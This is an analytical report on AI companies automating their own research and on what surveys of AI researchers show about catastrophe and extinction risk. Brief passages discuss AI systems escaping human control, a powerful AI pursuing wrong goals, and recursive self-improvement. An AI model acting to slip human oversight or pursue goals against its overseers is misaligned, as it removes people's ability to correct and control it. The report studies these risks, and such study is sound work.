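The link through coding has the best evidence. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex, which its own staff also use. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens of OpenAI employees, compared with 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median use of Codex in OpenAI's research department rose 56-fold, according to OpenAI. Use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal team, so heavy use of Codex isn't in itself a sign of AI research.

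Better coding also makes OpenAI's products cheaper to run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, helped improve the software that serves customers and cut the cost of serving them by 20%. OpenAI says the model made several of these improvements autonomously. OpenAI can use the computing power saved to serve more customers or run more experiments. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase.

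A training run that improves coding therefore counts as both product work and work on AI research, and nobody could sensibly assign its cost to just one. It is harder to judge how general the resulting ability is. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Software is fairly easy to check, since developers can measure whether a program runs faster. A model might become excellent at such tasks and still be mediocre at running a school, in which case training on code would produce less general ability than it appears to.

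### Automating the AI researcher

OpenAI plans to automate AI research. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called the more advanced system a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern level, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the more advanced system would also be able to set its own research questions, although OpenAI says it would work under human supervision.

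Most of the intern's work is practical and of a kind that OpenAI's customers also buy. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the stages of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

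A program that fixes training software is as specialized as one that reads scans, but OpenAI wants it because it would speed up progress on every later model. As with the earlier coding agent, whether this counts as applied or general work depends on the rule used to sort projects.

How large is that effect so far? Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development without needing ever more people and computing power. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Suppose that a gain of one point on the index increases a company's effective research effort by a fraction *x*. Algorithms have recently become more efficient at about the same rate as research effort has grown, so efficiency should also rise by about *x*. Past data suggest that this would add about 6.5*x* points to the index. The process sustains itself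 only if the first point eventually leads to more than one further point:

6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* > 0.154

Each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence of any gain. Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model, scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over those points, with natural logarithms because the gains compound, gives:

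ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9% a point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high. They don't find this entirely reassuring, because the effect of each point has probably been increasing, which the average doesn't show. Several of the inputs are also rough guesses. The result is still a useful check on the stronger claims about agent use, because the share of computing can rise 100-fold even if the process can't yet sustain itself.

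OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to get all the way to full self-improvement safely. Pistillo and colleagues warn that handing AI research to agents could cause people to lose control of AI.

### Are applications the goal or a by-product?

The companies' own accounts suggest that they build the most general models they can and then find uses for them, which makes applications largely a by-product of the pursuit of AGI. The 2024 figures are consistent with this, as OpenAI used nearly three times as much computing power for research as for customers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. If he is right, even the commercial strategy depends on general research. The evidence would be stronger if a company short of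 chips turned away paying customers to protect its experiments.

Others think that commercial pressure draws effort away from AGI. The share of OpenAI's computing that serves customers rose from about a quarter to half, and at MiniMax a video product that brought in about a third of revenue took a large part of the spending on final training runs. Both facts seem to support this view. But OpenAI's research budget grew in absolute terms, and without the extra customers the company might have had less money for research. Showing that products divert effort would require evidence that research spending fell while revenue rose, or that researchers moved to features that help only one product. Published figures are not detailed enough to show either.

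In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. AI research is a set of tasks too, so services could automate it piece by piece and help create new services, including superhuman ones. In his view, people would get the benefits of very advanced AI without building the usual idea of AGI, a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

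OpenAI's agents currently resemble the bounded services Drexler describes, in that they write code and monitor experiments while people choose the direction. One general model does all these jobs, which doesn't refute Drexler, because many separate services can run on the same model. It does count against the idea that each task needs its own specialised system, as does the way general models took over translation. Drexler's view would gain support if collections of limited tools kept matching more autonomous agents at lower cost, but would lose support if the automated researcher of 2028 chose its own questions and made discoveries that bounded services directed by people could not.

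In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations can change. A better model may therefore take years to make much difference to a hospital or a bank. They also expect people to remain in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

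Some evidence fits this. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But according to Axios, the share of active users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026, which is fast for any workplace technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a firm can buy a tool long before it reorganises its work around it. That reply would be much weaker if productivity outside the AI companies began to rise nearly as fast as the use of agents has.

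## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. The mean was about 18%. About a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and about a quarter gave 25% or more.

In the previous survey, about two-thirds of the researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

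### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has run the survey four times with nearly the same questions. Each time it emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues.

| Survey | Where they had published | Invited | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 1,634 | 352 |
| Summer 2022 | The same two conferences | About 4,270 | 738 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | Over 20,000 | 2,778 |
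| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |

The two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, both cover machine learning. Adding other venues in 2023 could have changed the results by bringing in a different kind of researcher, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. The 2022 and 2023 answers are therefore reasonably comparable.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the latest survey the largest of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, because 2,778 people had answered the previous one. The answers were also 21 months old when the results were published in September 2026.

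### What AI Impacts asked about risk

In 2016, AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median of 5% for 2022, but a much higher mean of 14%. The median was 5% again in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys and researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved 13 years earlier.

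The 2022 survey also introduced a more direct question, which had three versions by 2023. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the other two versions, one adds a specific cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the other instead adds a time limit of 100 years.

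These were the answers in 2023:

| Version | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the three versions, and 95% of respondents answered one of them, according to its *FAQ*. This has caused some confusion, because only about a quarter of respondents answered the version with the time limit, and readers who look at that version alone may conclude that the others skipped it. Nearly everyone also answered the older question with five outcomes, which gave a second measure of their views.

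None of the versions separates extinction from disempowerment, so the results don't show how much of the risk researchers attribute to extinction. A researcher who answers 10% might see a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, or those figures could be reversed.

### How much the wording matters

The median probability researchers gave for a catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI was twice the median for one caused by AI in general. This is odd, because the general question includes loss of control as well as other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. The probability for loss of control therefore can't logically be higher than the general probability.

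Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual was being inconsistent. The groups were random and fairly large, so there is no reason to think one was much more worried to begin with. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have long known that people can rate a detailed story as more probable than a more general one that includes it.

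The general version may give too low a figure because people who see it don't think of all the ways things might go wrong, or the loss-of-control version may give too high a figure because it suggests an answer.

Answers to the question with a time limit fit answers to the general question better. Their mean is 14.4%, slightly below the general question's 16.2%, as it should be, since the risk within 100 years is only part of the total. Taken literally, the two means imply that researchers place nearly nine-tenths of the risk in the next century. AI Impacts argues similarly from the medians that if the typical researcher sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%.

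Grace and colleagues report that across these three versions and the question with five outcomes, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. The highest figure must belong to the loss-of-control version, because that was the only question with a median of 10%. A journalist could have accurately reported that over a third of researchers saw this much danger, or that over half did, depending on the question.

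Other surveys have found similar effects. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, with many reworded questions, found a median probability of only 2% for an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts.

For the latest survey, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the question and 18.2% for all three versions combined. If half of the respondents again saw the general version, the other two versions together averaged about 18.1%. Those two could still have differed from each other, for example with 20% for loss of control and 16% for the version with a time limit. The combined average would hide such a difference, which AI Impacts included the separate versions to detect.

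The combined figure is still useful for comparing years. The equivalent for 2023 is:

(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) / 2,637 ≈ 16.6

The combined mean therefore rose from about 16.6% to 18.2% in just over a year.

### Did researchers' fear double?

On the general version of the question, the median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Saying that AI researchers' estimate of the risk doubled would be accurate for the median but would exaggerate the change.

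The median can jump because people like round numbers. Many researchers answer 5% or 10%, and few answer 7%. Suppose that 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 48 say 10%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.4%. If three researchers then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 7.55%.

The real median is similarly sensitive to small changes in the answers. It was 10% for all 1,489 people who answered one of the versions, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Portfolio reports that 51% of them gave at least 10%. If 2% of all respondents had answered 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have been below 10%.

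The evidence suggests a modest rise in concern, but even that is uncertain. AI Impacts invites researchers who published in a different year for each survey, and a small change in who answers could shift the average by a point or two.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Because a probability can't go below zero, an answer can be at most 10 percentage points below a median of 10%, but up to 90 points above it. Keeping the mean at 10% takes nine answers of zero for every answer of 100%.

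The spread of the answers shows how large this effect is. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three-quarters gave 25% or less. He doesn't name the survey, but its date and median match those of the survey discussed above, and his figures fit Portfolio's report that 26% gave at least 25%.

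These figures make it possible to estimate how worried the most worried quarter are. Suppose that the least worried quarter average 0.5%, the next quarter 5%, and the next 15%. If the top quarter average *x*, the overall mean is:

(0.5 + 5 + 15 + *x*) / 4 = 18.2

This gives *x* = 52.3, so the most worried quarter would put the chance of catastrophe at about one in two on average. The averages for the other three quarters are guesses. The top quarter would still average about 37% if the other researchers all gave the highest answers that the spread allows (1%, 10% and 25%), and about 62% if they all gave the lowest.

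The most worried quarter therefore account for at least half of the mean. Their typical answer is several times higher than either average. The averages represent the least worried quarter just as poorly, since they think the risk is 1% or less.

Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider can't simply defer to the experts. The researchers do disagree about how high the risk is, but half of them put it at 10% or higher.

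### What a median of 5% doesn't mean

The 2023 median of 5% is a probability, though people sometimes misread it as the share of AI researchers who expected human extinction. TIME correctly reported that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

A median alone can't show how many researchers expect a catastrophe. For example, if everyone surveyed answered 5%, the median would be 5% and nobody would expect one. If 51 of 100 answered 5% and the other 49 answered 90%, the median would also be 5%, but almost half would expect one.

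At most about a quarter of respondents to the latest survey expect a catastrophe, if "expecting" one means thinking it is at least as likely as not. Only 26% put the probability at 25% or more, and that group includes everyone who put it at 50% or more. The real share is probably well below a quarter, because worried people commonly give answers such as 25% or 30%.

A milder misreading appeared in headlines in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This claim correctly treats 5% as a probability, but it implies that researchers agree on the number when their opinions differ wildly, and it leaves out disempowerment.

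Respondents may also make different assumptions about whether governments will regulate AI, since the AI Impacts question doesn't specify this. A researcher might answer 5% because they think the technology is fairly safe, or because they think it is very dangerous but expect governments to restrict it in time. A reader made this point in reply to Hanania's article, and it means that a low answer isn't necessarily an argument against regulation.

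According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question. That could raise people's answers if they normally assume that someone will step in, but nobody can separate the effect of the word from the effect of who chose to attend.

### Hopes for very good outcomes

Researchers also see a good chance that AI will make life much better. In 2016, their median probability was 20% for an extremely good long-run outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one.

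In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people net optimists. Among them, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all respondents who were both optimistic and worried:

0.683 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

That is about a third of everyone who answered. The pessimists were also uncertain, since 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

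A researcher can expect AI to turn out well and still think a catastrophe is possible. She might give a 30% chance each to extremely good and fairly good outcomes, 20% to a neutral outcome, and 10% each to fairly bad and extremely bad outcomes. Neither "optimist" nor "doomer" would fully describe her, because she thinks AI is three times as likely to turn out well as badly but also sees a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome.

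This also makes it risky to compare surveys that ask different questions. She would count as positive in a survey that asked only whether AI will be good for the world, and as worried in one that asked only about extinction.

### Which dangers researchers worry about

AI Impacts also asks how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. In 2023 there were 11 scenarios, and more than half of the researchers thought that six of them deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Portfolio gives these results for the latest survey:

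| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 69–72% |
| AI makes inequality worse | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% |
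| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings, were also the top concern in 2023, when DailyAI reported a figure of 86%. Concern about them hasn't grown since, even though the technology for making them has improved enormously. But it had little room to grow, because so many people were already worried.

The scenarios closest to the popular idea of an AI that turns against people ranked well below deepfakes. This doesn't show that researchers consider false information worse than extinction, because "concern" combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher can choose "substantial" just because they are sure to cause trouble. A rogue AI is far less certain, so a researcher who chooses "substantial" for it must think it could be very bad.

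The figures on concern are a little hard to reconcile with the answers on extinction. About 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, but only 46% thought that a powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial concern. So at least about 5% of researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of those outcomes but didn't think this cause deserved substantial concern.

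Some of them may expect the danger to come more than 30 years from now, since the general question on extinction has no time limit. Others may have in mind a different cause, such as an engineered virus, which could kill a huge number of people without any AI having the wrong goals. This was one of the scenarios that concerned roughly 70% of researchers. A few may have written 10% without thinking hard about what it implied.

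The order of the questions could also affect the answers. For instance, reading about extinction might make people more worried about everything else. In 2023, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before AI Impacts mentioned extinction.

### Support for safety research

Researchers agree much more about the need to prioritise safety research than about the size of the risk. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 49% of researchers said society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI "more" or "much more" than it did at the time. The share rose to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

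The first jump is by far the largest, and it came before the release of ChatGPT, so the public attention that followed didn't cause it. The later figures are almost flat, but researchers were asked about the current level of priority, which has changed. If safety research grew between 2022 and 2024 and the same share still wanted more, researchers must have wanted a higher total in 2024 than in 2022.

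Support for safety research goes far beyond the people who see a large risk of extinction. If 72% want more of it and 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, at least 21% of researchers gave them a smaller chance but still want more safety research. (This treats the two results as if they came from the same people. AI Impacts asked different random groups, so it is only approximate.)

One reason is that safety research covers much more than extinction. AI Impacts's definition includes making systems easier to understand and more reliable, which is useful even to a researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly. Another is that a small risk can justify a lot of effort if the harm would be very large. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in either case the sensible aim is to make it many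 times smaller. That seems right for research, which costs little compared with what is at stake, but less obviously right for a policy with serious drawbacks of its own, such as stopping AI development for decades.

### Should AI develop faster or slower?

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asks respondents what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

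| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 38% | 34% |
| Current | 27% | 29% |
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| "Much slower" (included in "Slower") | 5% | 9% |

Opinion was evenly split in 2024, but the share of people who wanted "much slower" progress had almost doubled. The total share who wanted slower progress barely changed, so the share who wanted it only somewhat slower must have fallen, from about 30% to 25%.

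The "current" pace also changes over time. If progress sped up after 2023, someone who was content with the 2023 pace and still wanted it a year later would have had to answer "slower".

The question is about the worldwide pace of AI development, so a researcher who shares the common fear that a cautious country would fall behind its rivals can still answer "slower". That answer doesn't show that the researcher would support their own government if it slowed down alone.

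Many researchers who see a serious risk evidently don't want a slowdown even on these terms. If 51% give at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment and only 34% want slower progress, at least 17% see a risk of that size but would keep the current pace or go faster. They may think the possible benefits are worth the risk, since people would also die if cures for diseases were delayed. They may also doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer unless people used the extra time to work on safety.

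## Why do other surveys find that few researchers put extinction first?

Other surveys find this mainly because they ask a different question. When AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an existential catastrophe is, about half gave at least 10%. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked what worried researchers most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something else.

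### The University College London survey

There is no complete list of AI researchers, so O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, built their own. They gathered 43,325 articles posted in four AI categories of a popular preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The articles had 165,226 authors. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors, and they analysed 4,260 of the surveys completed over the next month.

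This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys. It includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. This is the survey discussed earlier, which included a question on whether AGI is inevitable.

Respondents answered the relevant question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team coded the 3,718 answers, meaning it sorted them into categories. It first tried software that groups similar texts, but this didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer up to three.

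These are some of the results:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as by criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| People misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| AI progress slowing down | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among researchers' worries, with about 126 answers, but the answers were spread over so many categories that even the most common worry appeared in only about one in ten. Existential risk was slightly more common than the average category, which had 2.7% of answers.

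Researchers' main worry seems to depend on their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The latter group was more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%. This doesn't show that believing in AGI causes the fear, but someone who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to consider it the greatest danger.

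The team also asked researchers to choose harms and benefits from lists that the Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

Researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, so these gaps are rough. But O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers who worked in Britain with the rest and found no large differences.

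### How much the 3% depends on coding

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, describes reading thousands of these answers. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and notes that more people worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI than about existential risk.

Those worries can be hard to tell apart. A researcher who fears that people will lose control of AI may have extinction in mind but not write the word. Adding the categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) to existential risk gives:

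3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0%

This is a generous upper limit for these five categories, because some answers may have had more than one of these codes and many of the people who gave them were probably not thinking of a catastrophe. The case for adding disempowerment is the strongest, because AI Impacts counts permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction. Including it would raise the UCL figure to at most 4.4%, which is still very low.

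Malicious use is harder to judge. One respondent in that category dismissed a rogue superintelligence and worried about people using much simpler AI for their own benefit. Others may have had an engineered virus in mind. Karanam found that few of those who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of something that could kill millions.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. UCL asked the same kind of question. In its survey, an answer about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen would fit naturally under "malicious use", even though the person who gave it feared a catastrophe. Axios gives no numbers, and the leaders of AI companies are a small and unusual group, so their answers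 can't correct the UCL figure. But they do show that a low score for "existential risk" doesn't mean people have little fear of disasters.

### The dispute over what the surveys show

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate misrepresents what AI researchers think. In their view, a few powerful people dominate the debate with extreme promises and threats, while most researchers see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and worry about how people will use it. They think a debate like this could alienate the public and make it harder for them to have a say. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

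*Visions, values, voices* (2025), where the team first published its results, also reported that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. So researchers who don't put extinction first aren't necessarily relaxed about AI.

The survey supports part of the team's conclusion, since researchers mention fraud, bias and unemployment more often than headlines about extinction would suggest. But it didn't ask how likely extinction was, so a low ranking doesn't show that researchers think it is unlikely. The answers also don't establish the team's claim that researchers see AI as normal technology. A researcher could worry most about jobs because she expects AI to become extraordinarily capable.

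AI Impacts criticised the UCL survey before the 2026 paper came out. It argued that the UCL survey was larger than its own 2023 survey but worse in most of the ways that matter:

- Only 4% of the people invited had taken part, compared with 15% in 2023.
- The team didn't seem to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.
- The team had chosen whom to survey in a way that wasn't transparent.
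- It had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

Comparing 4% with 15% is a little unfair because the figures count different things. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while 4% is the share of invited people whose answers the UCL team analysed. The 2026 paper's figures allow a better comparison.

| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7.6% | 15% |
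| Finished it | 5.3% | 14% |

AI Impacts still did much better, though it also paid people to take part and the UCL team didn't.

The complaint about transparency is weaker now, because the 2026 paper explains where the team found names and how it chose among them. It also describes two reminder emails sent to get more people to respond. According to the paper, the people who answered are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but it doesn't measure how they differ from those who didn't. The team kept only completed surveys from people who had agreed to take part on a consent form, so about 1,000 people seem to have finished the survey without giving that consent, which is still a little puzzling.

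O'Donovan and colleagues mention these criticisms in a footnote as an "interesting response" but don't answer them one by one. They argue instead that asking researchers for a probability, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

The complaint about division isn't very convincing, since the AI Impacts results show enormous disagreement. The complaint about framing is stronger, because a researcher who never thinks about extinction still has to produce a number if asked for one. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, had a similar objection. He declined to take part after reading AI Impacts' questions because he thought asking them in this way promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat.

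AI Impacts agrees that such forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. People used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they write it down.

AI Impacts and the UCL team disagree less about researchers' priorities than their argument suggests. AI Impacts itself says that, anecdotally, AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues than about human extinction, which is roughly what the UCL team found.

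### Why both results can be true

A survey can measure fear of a catastrophe in at least four ways. Respondents can say how likely the catastrophe is, whether it is plausible, how much concern it deserves, or whether it is their biggest worry. The last measure is much stricter than the others because each respondent can have only one biggest worry.

Imagine 100 researchers who answer both the AI Impacts question and the UCL question:

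| Researchers | Chance of existential catastrophe | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | Existential catastrophe |
| 18 | 20% | Criminals or armies using AI |
| 30 | 10% | False information or lost jobs |
| 49 | 2% | Something else |

In this group, 51 people give at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, but only three name it as their main worry. Newspapers could accurately report either that half of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction or something similar, or that 97% worry more about something else.

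One of the 30 who say 10% might also be almost certain that AI-generated lies will damage the next election in her country, because she has already seen some of them. Her 10% covers the whole future, so spread evenly over a century it comes to about 0.1% a year. If someone asked what worries her most, she would think of the election. Most people treat their health the same way. Many would put their chance of eventually dying of heart disease well above 10%, but would name the rent as their biggest worry.

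The two groups don't have to overlap. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it as her main worry, because nothing else would be nearly as bad.

With about eight billion people in the world, a 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths. It is hard to see how deepfakes could do as much harm. A researcher who ranked her worries by probability multiplied by damage would almost have to put extinction first, even if only part of her 10% was for literal extinction. So the 48 people in the example who give at least 10% but name something else must be ranking their worries differently. They may care more about problems that are already here, or about problems they can do something about.

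They may also not take their own 10% very seriously. If a researcher made up the number because a survey asked for it, her answer to the UCL question probably better reflects what she thinks about day to day. Her answer to the AI Impacts question would still be informative, since she could have written zero.

### Other surveys, by the question they asked

The best-known survey about plausibility, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), was done a few months before ChatGPT came out and is now mainly of historical interest. It surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those surveyed, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

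"Plausible" has no fixed meaning here, so one person might use it for a 1% chance while another might require 20%. The question also covered only decisions made by AI, which left out disasters that people cause with AI's help. But an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so a researcher could agree without thinking that AI might cause human extinction.

In the most recent survey, a small one, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It is useful because the same people answered several kinds of question. Playtech reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

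When Cybernews asked for the main risk of the next ten years, only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Human misuse came first at 37.9%, followed by structural effects, such as a few companies gaining too much power, at 28.2%.

Among the same 103 people, the share who seemed worried fell from 64% to just over 40% and then to 20% as the question changed, which could happen without anyone changing their mind. The questions also cover different events and periods, so the type of question can't explain the whole fall. As in the UCL survey, "misuse" covered everything from disinformation to biological weapons.

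The pattern is more reliable than the individual percentages. Even in a random sample of 103 people, a result of 20.4% would be consistent with a true figure between about 13% and 28%. There is no reason to think this sample was random. Cybernews accepted people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, and 43.7% of them were in Europe. The survey also took place a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. This may have affected the answers, because the subject was fresh in people's minds.

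A study by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT asked how likely a much smaller disaster was. According to the University of Queensland (2026), 272 AI experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI in the next five years at 10% or more, whereas AI Impacts' median of 10% covers the whole future. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and that the estimate assumed no further safeguards. A single severe hurricane can cause financial losses on that scale, so an expert could think such an event quite likely and human extinction almost impossible.

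Other surveys measure general attitudes to AI and reveal little about fears of extinction. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts and the public both wanted more regulation. They also describe a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. Like the worried optimists in the AI Impacts survey, 40.9% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

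| Survey | Population | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Probability of an AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| University of Queensland, 2026 | 272 AI experts | Probability of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | At least 10% |
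| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Language-processing researchers | Plausibility of a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| Cybernews, 2026 | As above | Plausibility of a major risk from self-improving AI within five years | 64% very or somewhat plausible |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | As above | Level of concern about an AI catastrophe | 43% substantial or extreme |
| Cybernews, 2026 | As above | Main risk, from a list | 20% chose AI with the wrong goals |
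| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | Main worry, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| Pew, 2025 | 1,013 AI experts in the United States | General outlook | 56% expected a positive effect |

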